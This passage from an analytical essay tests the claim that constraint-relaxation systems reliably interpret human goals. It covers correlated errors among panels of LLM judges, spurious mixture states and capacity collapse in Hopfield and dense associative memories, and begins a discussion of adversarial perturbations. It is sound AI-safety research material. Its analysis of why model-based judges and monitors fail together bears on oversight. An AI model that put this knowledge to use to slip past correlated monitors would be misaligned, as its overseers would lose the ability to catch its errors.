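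Several groups have since applied Kish's formula to panels of models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checks labels for online shops.

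| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found in tests that even 32 judges counted as about two, though other measures of the variety in the judges' errors gave figures of up to 6.5.

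Averages like these don't show how often all the judges are wrong at once, which matters most for a catastrophic misreading. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate independent judges.

Kohli found that the difficulty of the questions, the cause in the harmless example above, explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading models all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, points to shared misconceptions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of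 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

People's errors seem to be more independent than models' errors. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the main dataset was 5.8, against 2.2 for the models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This may help Loosemore's case somewhat, since human beings are his only working examples of swarm relaxation. But even at those lower correlations, a crowd of human forecasters, however large, would be worth only between three and ten independent ones.

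Correlated judges can still help. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members. Real differences between judges help too, if one can find them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to estimate how differently 38 models produce text. The pairs that differed most shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the pairs that differed least. The developer's name is a poor guide to these differences. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to check.

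All of this evidence compares whole models, but Loosemore was talking about constraints inside one mind, and the parts of a mind might specialize in ways that whole models don't. Still, different companies built these models with different methods and partly different data, so it's hard to see why thousands of constraints that one network learned from one body of data would fail much more independently than the models do.

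### Converging on the same concepts

Models may also share concepts, which is more welcome than sharing errors. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks converge on a shared internal representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. If the hypothesis is right, it supports Loosemore's claim that separate systems will drift towards the same concepts. Kim and colleagues also mention work from 2025 that translated one model's internal representations into another's, which sounds a lot like Loosemore's translator concepts.

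Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks, whether or not the networks have more in common. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same items close together, but the distances between those items didn't match.

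*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement reaches further than that. For each network, the researchers drew the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one tree, then counted how many links two trees shared. This large-scale structure also converged as models became more capable. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

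This supports Loosemore's argument as far as the general arrangement of concepts goes, since independently built machines may well all place manipulation near deception and deception near harm. But whether a borderline case counts as force depends on how far it lies from the clear cases, and the networks differ in those distances. So the tests leave plenty of room for Gotcha cases. They also compare networks with one another rather than with people, and two networks can agree on a concept that no human shares.

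The same convergence undermines his claim about independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that better models share more of their remaining mistakes, which suggests that minds converging on the truth don't keep only unrelated mistakes, as they could in principle. They regard similar internal representations as a possible reason. If that is the reason, a designer who wants a second machine to catch the first one's misreadings would do best to choose one that represents the world differently. But such a machine may be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but it still made more mistakes than the three most accurate models voting by themselves.

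## Can a network settle on a consistent state that nobody intended?

A network can reach a wrong answer because many constraints share an error, but it can also do so when every weight accurately records the examples it came from. The rule that turns stored patterns into attractors also creates attractors that nobody stored, which physicists call spurious states, and the network settles into these just as readily. *Artificial Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes by Mehlig (2019), describes convergence to them as "undesirable but inevitable".

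Loosemore's argument holds only if the state that best fits the constraints is the one people intended and the network reaches that state. A spurious state could fit the constraints better than the intended one, or the network could settle in it before reaching the best fit.

### Patterns turned upside down

The simplest spurious state is a stored pattern with every sign reversed, like the all-minus state of the three-unit network. If the stored pattern represents the correct reading of an order, the reversed pattern gets every aspect of the order wrong but fits the weights equally well.

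Designers can deal with inverted patterns fairly easily. Evidence or a bias that favors the right signs gives the original pattern lower energy than its inverse, although a network that starts close to the inverse may still stay there. Designers can also build the energy from the cubes of the overlaps instead of their squares, which gives a stored pattern low energy and its inverse high energy.

### A majority that nobody stored

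Mixture states are harder to get rid of. Take a large network that stores a few random patterns p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on by Hebb's rule, and let m₁, m₂, m₃ be the overlaps of its current state with each of them. Putting Hebb's weights into the formulas for net input and energy gives, for each unit,

h = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + m₃p₃ + …

where each p stands for that pattern's entry at the unit, and for the whole network

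E/N = −½ (m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + …)

In a stored pattern, one overlap is 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the energy per unit is −1/2.

Now set every unit to the majority vote of three patterns, x = sign(p₁ + p₂ + p₃). McGraw and Menzinger (2002), in *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit*, work through what happens:

1. All three patterns agree on about a quarter of the units. On the rest, one pattern disagrees with the other two, and each pattern is the odd one out on a quarter of all units. So x matches p₁ on three quarters of the units and differs from it on one quarter, which makes the overlap 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The same goes for p₂ and p₃.
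2. The net input to each unit is therefore ½(p₁ + p₂ + p₃). This equals 3/2 in size where the patterns are unanimous and 1/2 elsewhere, and it always has the sign of the majority, which is the unit's own sign. No unit flips, so the mixture is stable.
3. Its energy per unit is −½ × 3 × ¼ = −3/8. By the network's own measure, the mixture is three quarters as good as a real memory.

A mixture of two patterns isn't stable. The patterns cancel on half of the units, leaving them with no net input, so the slightest bias towards one pattern makes those units match it. Mixtures of any odd number of patterns are stable, though the fit gets worse as the number rises, and the energy per unit approaches −1/π, or about −0.32.

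Each pattern can also enter a mixture with its signs reversed, so k patterns out of K can combine in 2ᵏ × C(K, k) ways, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from K. The sum over all odd k, which counts the patterns and their inverses as mixtures of one, is (3ᴷ − (−1)ᴷ)/2, and it roughly triples with each new pattern.

| Stored patterns | Mixtures of three | Mixtures of three or more |
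|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 80 | 112 |
| 10 | 960 | 29,504 |
| 20 | 9,120 | about 1.7 billion |

These numbers apply to networks large enough that the patterns don't interfere with one another, and they exclude mixtures that weight some patterns more than others. A network that stores a great many patterns has another kind of spurious state, the spin-glass state, which doesn't resemble any small set of stored patterns.

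The danger is smaller than the number of attractors suggests, because that number doesn't measure the size of their basins. In McGraw and Menzinger's simulations of a Hopfield network with 1,000 units and five patterns, the network nearly always recovered the target if its starting state had an overlap of at least about 0.1 with it. A random starting state has an overlap of about 0.03. Mixtures are mainly a danger when the starting state doesn't clearly favor one pattern over the others.

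### Two sedatives and no one watching

An invented example shows how a mixture could matter for a goal. A hospital machine has learned three safe ways to carry out the order "help the patient sleep". It can give two sedatives together and have someone check on the patient during the night, or it can give either sedative alone without checks.

| Aspect | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Majority |
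|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Give the first sedative | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Give the second sedative | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Check on the patient overnight | yes | no | no | no |

Each reading is acceptable. Their majority gives the patient both drugs and leaves them alone all night.

To test whether a network would hold that state, we can use 100 units, 25 for each aspect, and store the three readings by Hebb's rule without the factor 1/N. In the majority state, the units for the lights have a net input of 147 in the direction of their current sign, and all the others have 47, so no unit flips. If someone reverses any seven units, the network returns to the majority state, which makes this unwanted state an attractor. The three stored readings are more stable and survive any 16 reversals.

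The network could easily end up in the mixture state. For example, both drugs might be on the bedside table, and the family might have asked that no one disturb the patient. If those cues set the starting state, the network begins in the mixture and stays there.

The weights can't rule this out because each one links only two units. The plan is dangerous because it combines the first drug, the second drug and no checks, and any two of these occur together in one of the acceptable readings. Loosemore allows constraints that join more than two concepts, and one such constraint against giving both drugs without checks would make the plan much less attractive. A machine with some knowledge of pharmacology might supply that constraint even if nobody had thought of this case. His argument relies on such knowledge, which the toy network lacks.

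The example proves that safe readings can combine into a stable, dangerous blend, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in real systems. The four aspects are equally large and the three readings are exactly uncorrelated, which simplifies the arithmetic but is unlikely in practice. The blend is dangerous only because of what the units represent. If the same units stood for curtains, lamps, music and tea, it would be odd but harmless.

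### Impossible cubes and fancy bedrooms

The researchers who popularized these networks found almost at once that their 16-unit model of the Necker cube sometimes settled on an impossible cube, a blend of the two proper readings. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems* rates these states by goodness, where higher is better. Either proper reading scores 6.4, and the blends score 4.8, three quarters as high.

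In a typical blend, the upper four corners follow one reading and the lower four follow the other. A proper reading satisfies 12 supporting links, one for each edge of the cube. The blend satisfies only eight, but no two units that inhibit each other are both on. Each unit that is off gets 0.4 from one active neighbor, 0.2 from its bias and −1.2 from two active rivals, so it stays off. Every unit's state fits its inputs, even though the units together represent a cube that can't exist.

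The handbook also explains how such a state forms. A unit from one reading comes on, and then a unit from the other comes on because it has no direct link to the first and nothing else inhibits it. Each activates nearby units that support it, and by the time the two groups interact, both are too strongly established for either to turn the other off. This happens more often when units switch directly between off and on than when they change gradually, since gradual change lets them influence one another before they are fully on or off.

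*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, describes a model closer to everyday concepts. Its 40 units stand for descriptors of rooms, such as "oven", "sofa" and "very small". The researchers asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms and to say which descriptors applied. They slightly edited the resulting 80 descriptions to bring out certain points, then used them to set the weights. Pairs of descriptors that tended to occur together got positive weights, and pairs that tended to exclude each other got negative ones.

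The network has 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion. When the researchers kept "ceiling" and one other descriptor on, it always settled into one of five states, each describing a typical room of one kind. With "oven" on, it settled on a small kitchen with a stove, a sink, a refrigerator and a toaster.

When they fixed both "bed" and "sofa" as on, the network produced what they call a large, fancy bedroom, with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. The default bedroom is medium-sized, so the network had adjusted the size to suit the furniture. No one had described this as a sixth type of room, but it is a perfectly good one.

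Goodness stays high between bedroom, office and living room, but falls well below zero between bedroom, kitchen and bathroom. Rumelhart and colleagues call mixtures of very different rooms "poor rooms indeed". This gives Loosemore's argument some support, because here the weights give the silly combinations low goodness. But there is an important difference from the hospital example. Most of what makes a kitchen-bathroom silly shows up in pairs of descriptors, such as an oven and a bathtub, and the model's weights can record pairs.

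### Shaking the network loose

One remedy is noise. If units sometimes move against their net input, the network can climb out of a shallow valley and find a deeper one. A temperature T sets how often units do this. A unit with net input h becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)). At zero temperature, this is ordinary relaxation.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Spin-glass models of neural networks*, worked out how noise affects a large network with a few stored patterns. Above a critical temperature, none of these patterns is stable. Below it, the patterns and their inverses are stable, but mixtures of the patterns become stable only below about 0.46 of the critical temperature.

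The noise causes few errors in recall. With Hebb's weights, the critical temperature is 1, and the overlap m with a recalled pattern at temperature T solves m = tanh(m/T). At T = 0.46, m ≈ 0.97, so only about 1.5% of the units are wrong at any moment.

Simulated annealing uses noise more systematically. The network starts at a high temperature and cools slowly. If it stays in equilibrium, the odds between two states depend exponentially on their difference in goodness divided by the temperature. In the handbook's example, a state with goodness 5 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with goodness 4 at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. Slow enough cooling therefore leads to the best state overall.

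But the state with the lowest energy may not be the intended one. In a second 1985 paper, *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, Amit and his coauthors found that the stored patterns have the lowest energy only when there are fewer than about 0.05 of them per unit, or about 50 in a network of 1,000 units. Above that limit, perfect annealing would leave the network in a state that matches none of its memories, even though ordinary relaxation could still recall them.

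Outside evidence can have the same effect with only three patterns. In the hospital network, with the factor 1/N restored, the mixture's energy per unit is 1/8 higher than that of a proper reading. If the situation adds a constant input of size b that pushes every unit towards the mixture, the mixture's energy falls by b per unit, but a proper reading's falls by only b/2, because the two overlap by half. The mixture therefore has the lowest energy of all once b exceeds 1/4, which is only about a quarter of the pull that the weights exert on each unit in a proper reading. Annealing would then find the dangerous plan, and a network that had stopped early in a local minimum might have been safer.

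### Unlearning

Hopfield and two colleagues proposed a different remedy in 1983, which they called unlearning. Their method lets the network settle from a random start, then applies Hebb's rule in reverse, with a small strength ε, to the state it reaches. Others have compared unlearning to dreaming.

Its effect on a three-pattern mixture can be calculated for a large network. Each dose raises the mixture's energy per unit by ε/2. It raises the energy per unit of a state that overlaps with the mixture by q by only εq²/2, so the three patterns in the mixture, which each overlap with it by 1/2, rise by ε/8. Each dose also subtracts ε from the net input that holds each unit of the mixture in place. That input starts at only 1/2 for the units on which the patterns disagree, so the mixture becomes unstable once the doses add up to more than 1/2. At that point, the weakest units in the three stored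 patterns still have a net input of about 3/4, down from 1.

Unlearning can remove a mixture without destroying the memories behind it, but only if the network reaches that mixture during unlearning. Random starts mostly lead to attractors with wide basins. They also lead to stored patterns, which unlearning then weakens. A spurious state with a narrow basin could survive any amount of practice and appear later, when an unusual situation starts the network inside that basin, which would be one of Loosemore's Gotcha cases.

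### Do mixtures come from crude units?

Real neurons have more than two states. In *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, Roudi and Treves (2003) studied units that are silent below a threshold and respond in proportion to their input above it, with no upper limit. They checked equal mixtures of two patterns and of three.

Roudi and Treves found no stable mixtures when the stored patterns used more than two levels of activity. In simulations with 10,000 units, the network started with equal overlaps with three patterns and always settled into one of them. Mixtures were stable only when the patterns were binary, and only in a limited range of conditions. Roudi and Treves conclude that stable mixtures are "almost a pathological feature" of binary coding. Removing most of the connections between units didn't change this.

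This is Loosemore's best available reply, since he never proposed building a mind from on-off units. But graded activity alone doesn't eliminate mixtures. McGraw and Menzinger mainly studied a network whose units vary continuously but each have two preferred values. With strong connections, it settled from random starts into a stored pattern about 10% more often than a Hopfield network did, and into mixtures correspondingly less often. The mixtures still occurred, with about 0.7 times the energy of a stored pattern.

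A recent theorem suggests the opposite. *Mixed Memories in Hopfield Networks* (Gayrard, 2025) considers every network of binary units whose energy is a sum of some function F of the overlaps, where F increases for positive overlaps. The classical network uses squares, "dense" networks use higher powers, and "modern" networks use exponentials. Dense and modern networks can store far more patterns than the classical one.

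Gayrard proved that the mixtures in all these networks come from one family, which doesn't depend on F. Each mixture is specified by its overlaps with the patterns it blends. One five-pattern mixture, for instance, has an overlap of 1/2 with two patterns and 1/4 with the other three. A given network has the mixtures whose overlaps satisfy a set of inequalities involving F. Mixtures in equal parts, such as the majority of three, don't have to satisfy any inequalities, so every network of this type has them. For the classical, dense and modern networks, Gayrard also proved that the mixtures are local minima of the energy, as long as the number of stored patterns doesn't grow too fast with the size of the network.

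Mixtures still exist with higher powers, which make the inequalities easier to satisfy. A dense network therefore allows some mixtures that the classical one excludes, but its mixtures are shallower. The majority of three stored patterns has 3/4 of a single stored pattern's energy when the energy uses squares, 3/8 with cubes and 3/16 with fourth powers.

The theorem covers binary units and random binary patterns, so it doesn't contradict Roudi and Treves, who found that mixtures disappear when both the units and the patterns are graded. A designer can therefore avoid these mixtures, but not by changing the energy function alone. Neither result covers Loosemore's system, whose constraints can have structure of their own. A claim that such a system has no unintended attractors would need a separate proof.

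### When a blend is the right answer

Roudi and Treves illustrate the problem with a mule. A network that has stored a horse and a donkey may, when given a mule as input, get stuck in a mixture of the two when it should have retrieved one or the other. But the animal is a mule, so a network without mixtures would be certain to misidentify it.

Kimoto and Okada (2002), in *Mixed states on neural network with structural learning*, argue that mixtures of stored patterns are "not simply a side effect". They build on a model by Parga and Rolls that stores views of objects from different angles and uses a learning rule to link views of the same object. When those links are strong enough, any one view leads the network to a mixture of all the object's views, so the network recognizes the object from any side.

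In Kimoto and Okada's version, only a small fraction of the units are active in each pattern. As that fraction approaches zero, the majority-vote mixture stops being stable, and the mixture that remains stable is the one in which a unit is on if *any* of the patterns has it on. Applied to instructions, this would mean doing everything that any reading calls for. That might be fine for a shopping list, but with a drug chart it could mean giving a patient every drug that any reading calls for.

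A mixture is a catastrophic misreading only if it is badly wrong, held firmly and acted on before anyone corrects it. The fancy bedroom and the hospital mixture are both held firmly, but the first is harmless and the second could kill someone. The energy function doesn't capture this difference, because it measures only how well the parts of a state agree with one another. Whether a consistent state is also the intended one depends on what its units stand for, and on whether some constraint represents the fact that would make the plan unacceptable.

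## What happens when a network has too much to remember?

The networks in the last section stored only a few patterns. A machine that understands what people mean by happiness would have to store a great many and keep adding more, and Loosemore's argument requires its interpretations to stay reliable as it does. In the classical Hopfield network, memories stay reliable as more are added until their number reaches a definite limit, at which point almost all of them fail together.

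### Signal and crosstalk

Let N units store K random patterns by Hebb's rule, and put the network exactly in pattern 1. Its overlap with that pattern is 1, so the last section's formula for a unit's net input becomes

h = p₁ + (m₂p₂ + m₃p₃ + …)

where the p's are again the patterns' entries and the m's are overlaps. The first term is the signal, which has size 1 and always points the right way. The terms in brackets are the crosstalk, the interference from all the other patterns.

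Two random patterns rarely have an overlap of exactly zero. Their overlap is an average of N coin tosses, with variance 1/N, so in a network of 1,000 units it is typically about 0.03, positive or negative. Crosstalk is the sum of K of these overlaps, so its variance is about K/N, a ratio called the load, α.

A unit goes wrong if the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. In a large network with load α, the crosstalk follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √α. The chance of an error is therefore Φ(−1/√α), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. At a load of 0.138, the standard deviation is 0.37. The signal is 2.69 times as large, and the chance that a given unit is wrong is about 0.36%.

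In this formula, the chance of an error is 0.38% at a load of 0.14 and only 1.3% at 0.2, with no sudden jump at 0.138, so the memory appears to fade slowly.

### How the first errors cause more

The formula covers only the first step. Once some units have flipped, the overlap with pattern 1 is below 1, so the signal is weaker. The crosstalk also grows, because those units flipped in the direction the other patterns were pulling, which brings the network slightly closer to those patterns. Both changes cause more units to flip. At low loads each round of errors is much smaller than the one before and the process soon stops, but at the limit the rounds no longer shrink.

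Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out where this happens in 1985, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. Dehghani gives their result as three linked equations for the final overlap, the size of the crosstalk and the network's sensitivity to small pushes. With a little algebra these reduce to one:

√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) e^(−y²)

Here y is the final ratio of signal to crosstalk, divided by √2, and the final overlap is erf(y), a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 as y increases. The right-hand side peaks at about 0.525, near y = 1.51. If α is above 0.138, the left-hand side is larger than that peak, so no state close to the stored pattern can sustain itself.

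Solving the equation at several loads shows how much damage the feedback does:

| Load (patterns per unit) | Units wrong at the first step | Units wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 0.13 | 0.28% | 0.64% |
| Just below 0.138 | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 0.14 | 0.38% | recall lost |

The overlap with the stored pattern is still 0.967 just before the limit, but just past it the only remaining solution has an overlap of zero. In simulations, a small overlap survives, but far too little to count as recall. A network of a million units recalls almost 99% of units correctly with 137,000 stored patterns, but recall fails with 139,000.

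In Loosemore's gas, by contrast, adding 1.5% more molecules raises the pressure by only about 1.5%. His analogy fits networks much better at low loads. Komlos and Paturi (1988) proved that a lightly loaded network which starts reasonably close to a stored pattern ends up with only a tiny fraction of its units wrong, about e^(−1/(4α)) at load α. Halving the load squares that fraction, which makes it much smaller still.

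Checking only whether the network returns roughly the right pattern gives little warning of the collapse. Plotting the error rate could show it accelerating, and the change is less sharp in a small network. An overloaded network still has many energy minima and settles into one as firmly as before, but most of them bear little relation to anything it stored. This failure is harder to notice than if the network returned nothing.

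### How many patterns is too many?

Hopfield had found the limit by experiment before anyone derived it. According to Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, he estimated in 1982 that a network could store about 0.15 patterns per unit. The answer also depends on what counts as success. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (McEliece, Posner and colleagues, 1987) used coding theory to study exact recall, in which not one unit may be wrong. For 1,000 units, the main limits are:

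| Requirement | Formula | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Every stored pattern comes back without an error | N/(4 ln N) | 36 |
| Stored patterns have the lowest energy | about 0.05N | 50 |
| A typical pattern comes back without an error | N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| Patterns come back with up to 1.6% of units wrong | about 0.138N | 138 |
| The best possible weights between pairs of units | 2N | 2,000 |

As a network grows, the limits for exact recall allow fewer patterns per unit. At a million units, the strictest limit is about 18,000 patterns, or 0.018 per unit.

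The last row comes from Elizabeth Gardner, who calculated in 1988 the maximum number of random patterns that any choice of weights could store. Hebb's rule reaches only about 7% of that maximum, so the rule itself causes much of the problem. Later methods related to unlearning raise capacity to about one pattern per unit.

### Patterns that resemble one another

All these figures are for patterns that are random and unrelated, which human values aren't. Honesty, kindness and respect for someone's wishes usually lead to the same behaviour. They can be told apart only by the minority of cases where they conflict, such as whether to tell a frightened patient the full diagnosis.

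Suppose a network uses Hebb's rule to store several such patterns, each a copy of one prototype with a random 20% of its entries reversed. Any two of these examples have an overlap of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, however large the network is. When the network is in the state of one example, the signal is 1 at a unit where that example differs from the prototype. Each of the other examples pulls on the unit with a strength of 0.36, and because 80% of them have the prototype's sign there, the average pull is 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216 towards the prototype. Five other examples produce an average pull of 1.08, which is more than the signal.

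Six related patterns are enough to start erasing one another's distinctive features, even in a network of a million units, where the load would be 0.000006. The errors no longer cancel because they all point towards the prototype. If the patterns were values, the network would keep what they have in common and lose the cases where they conflict.

### Right for a moment

Even after this collapse, a network can still approach a stored pattern before drifting away from it. Clark (2025), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, studied networks of graded units loaded beyond their limit. When such a network starts fairly close to a stored pattern, its overlap with the pattern first rises quickly, often to a high value, and then slowly declines. The valley around the pattern is gone, but a region of gentle slope remains, and the network takes a long time to drift through it.

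Clark found that the best overlap the network reached at any time declines smoothly as the load passes the limit. In a classical network whose units all update together, the first step can bring the state closer to the stored pattern at loads of up to about 0.64.

This allows graceful degradation only if the system stops at the right moment. The best time to read out the memory depends on how close the network was to it at the start, which is information a machine in use wouldn't have. The energy wouldn't show that the network had gone too far either. Lower energy counts as a better interpretation, and the energy keeps falling while the overlap with the memory declines. An overloaded machine could therefore read an instruction correctly at first and misread it after running longer.

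### A sharper energy

Loosemore could answer that all this is a fault of one old design. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, revived a way around the limit that physicists had explored in the 1980s. Let S be the sum of ξᵢsᵢ over all the units, which is N times the overlap with one stored pattern. The energy of a dense associative memory is

E = −N^(1−n) Σ Sⁿ

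where the outer sum runs over the stored patterns. With n = 2 this is the classical energy, apart from a constant factor.

Raising the power n reduces the influence of weak resemblances. Each pattern pulls on a unit with a strength of roughly its overlap to the power n − 1. In a network of 1,000 units, an unrelated pattern with a typical overlap of 0.03 pulls about 3% as strongly as the correct one when n = 2, but only 0.1% as strongly when n = 3. The network can therefore store far more patterns before their combined interference outweighs the correct pattern's pull.

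Krotov and Hopfield calculated the ratio of signal to crosstalk as the square root of N^(n−1) / (K × (2n−3)!!), where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. It equals 1 for n = 2 and 3 for n = 3. For a typical pattern to come back without an error, the number of stored patterns can be at most about

K = N^(n−1) / (2 (2n−3)!! ln N)

| Network of 1,000 units | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
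| Patterns stored with 0.36% of units wrong at the first step | 138 | 46,000 |
| Patterns stored without errors | 72 | 24,000 |
| Related examples (20% noise) before the prototype's pull wins | 6 | 14 |

The gain for unrelated patterns is very large. With an exponential energy it is even larger, and the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with N. One update step of a continuous version of such a network performs the same calculation as the attention mechanism in language models.

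Higher powers also let the network represent constraints that link more than two units. Krotov and Hopfield demonstrate this with the "exclusive or" function, whose output is on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. They use three units, two for the inputs and one for the output, and store the four valid combinations. With n = 2, the four patterns cancel out in every pairwise weight, so all eight possible states have the same energy and nothing distinguishes the valid ones. With n = 3, the four valid states have low energy and the four invalid ones have high energy. The hospital machine in the last section needed a constraint of this kind.

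Dense memories still have a limit. Clark calculated that when overlaps are cubed, recall collapses just as abruptly, at about 0.08N² patterns (80,000 for 1,000 units).

The extra capacity also requires a larger network if all connections are pairwise, because an equivalent network of that kind needs an additional unit for every stored pattern. Storing 24,000 patterns takes 25,000 units in all, or slightly less than one pattern per unit.

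The last row of the table is more worrying for a machine that has to learn human values. Going from squares to cubes multiplies the number of unrelated patterns a network can store by more than 300, but it raises the number of closely related ones only from six to fourteen, and again a larger network doesn't help. Keeping many similar patterns apart takes a much higher power.

### From many features to one prototype

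A higher power also changes how the network decides. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 memories to recognize handwritten digits. The networks learned these memories during training, and they didn't have to be copies of the images. With n = 2 or 3, many memories contributed to each decision. The memories looked like fragments that could belong to several digits, and most of them supported three to five digits at once.

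With n = 30, most memories looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% of the memories counted as evidence for only one digit. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, no other memory contributed even 90% as much as the largest contributor. Krotov and Hopfield call this a move from features to prototypes. Accuracy was best at intermediate powers but was still competitive at n = 20, so a designer who looked only at the error rate might not notice how differently the network was working.

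Such a network still decides by many weak constraints in one sense, because the match between an image and a memory is a sum over 784 pixels, and no single pixel matters much. Random noise in the image still averages out. But the memories no longer correct one another. Suppose one memory has the wrong label and an overlap of 0.9 with the current input, while correctly labeled memories have overlaps of 0.8. Two correct memories are enough to outweigh the wrong one when n is 2 or 3, but it takes 31 when n is 30.

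The closest memory has become a single point of failure, like the hub that could override a hundred other units. A dense memory with n = 3 largely avoids this problem. It stores thousands of unrelated patterns and still lets many features contribute to each decision, so it is probably the best version of his reply. But it can't keep many closely related values apart, and the powers that do keep them apart tend to let one memory determine each decision.

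### New attractors beyond the limit

Losing individual memories can damage a network, but it can also be how the network learns something general. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, studied classical networks that store many noisy examples of the same prototype, as in the calculation above. An example with a share f of its entries reversed strengthens the prototype (1 − 2f)² times as much as a perfect copy would. At 20% noise, a hundred examples therefore strengthen it as much as 36 perfect copies would, although the network never stored the prototype itself.

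In one experiment, a network of 250 units stored examples of a single prototype alongside as many as 1,000 unrelated patterns. With enough examples, nearly all starting states near the prototype led to it. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2025), a typical network had 256 units and stored 2,000 patterns, more than 50 times the usual limit, with 100 for each of 20 prototypes. The individual examples were unstable, but the network formed stable prototypes.

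*Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming* (2023) argues that with enough examples of one class, the minima for the examples and for their mixtures merge into one wide valley centered on the true pattern. This could be an advantage for a machine that learns from human behaviour. No single bad example would matter much, and what thousands of examples of helping people have in common might be close to what we mean by help.

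There is still a limit, but it now applies to the number of prototypes, and McAlister and colleagues put it at the same 0.138 per unit. A network with too few examples of each prototype can also fall between the two regimes. It then has too many patterns to keep the individual examples and too little support for the prototypes, so only useless attractors are stable. A prototype also leaves out whatever is rare. If people usually welcome help but occasionally have good reason to refuse it, the refusals are most likely to be lost.

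Image generators seem to go through a similar change. Pham studied diffusion models, which produce an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Models trained on few images mostly reproduced them. With more training data, the models began to repeatedly produce certain images that weren't in the training set, which Pham identifies as spurious states. With still more data, these became rarer and the models produced varied new images. Larger models needed more training data to make this change, as expected if they can memorize more. Pham regards the spurious states as the first signs of generalization, but doesn't claim to have shown that they cause it.

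Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, show how spurious states can be useful in a classical network. They built each stored pattern by combining a few features from a fixed set, then increased the number of patterns in networks of 32,000 units. At first the stored patterns were stable. Past the limit, the network lost them and the hidden features became attractors, although it had never stored any feature on its own. With still more patterns, the stored patterns became stable again, and so did unseen combinations of the same features.

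This happens because the network now stores the features and represents every example as a mixture of them. Mixtures that would be errors in an ordinary memory are correct here, because any combination of features is a valid pattern in this experiment. With human goals, some combinations of acceptable parts are unacceptable. Every part of the hospital machine's dangerous plan also belonged to an acceptable plan, so a network that makes every combination of familiar features stable would make the dangerous plan stable too.

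## Can small, deliberate changes push the network into the wrong state?

The earlier recall tests used random disturbances. Dehghani, for example, flipped 28% of the units in a stored pattern, and the network still recovered it. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen because it causes an error, and it can do so even when random noise of the same size has no effect. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) reproduces an example in which an image classifier mistakes a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon. Similar attacks can make the software in self-driving cars misread traffic signs.

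Loosemore's case relies on small errors canceling one another out. Errors that someone has chosen can all point the same way.

### Ten thousand small pushes

Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every input goes up or down at random by a small amount e, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by √10,000 × e, or 100e. If instead every input with a weight of +1 goes up by e and every input with a weight of −1 goes down by e, the changes all add up and the total shifts by 10,000e. This is a hundred times the typical random shift, even though no single input changes by more than e.

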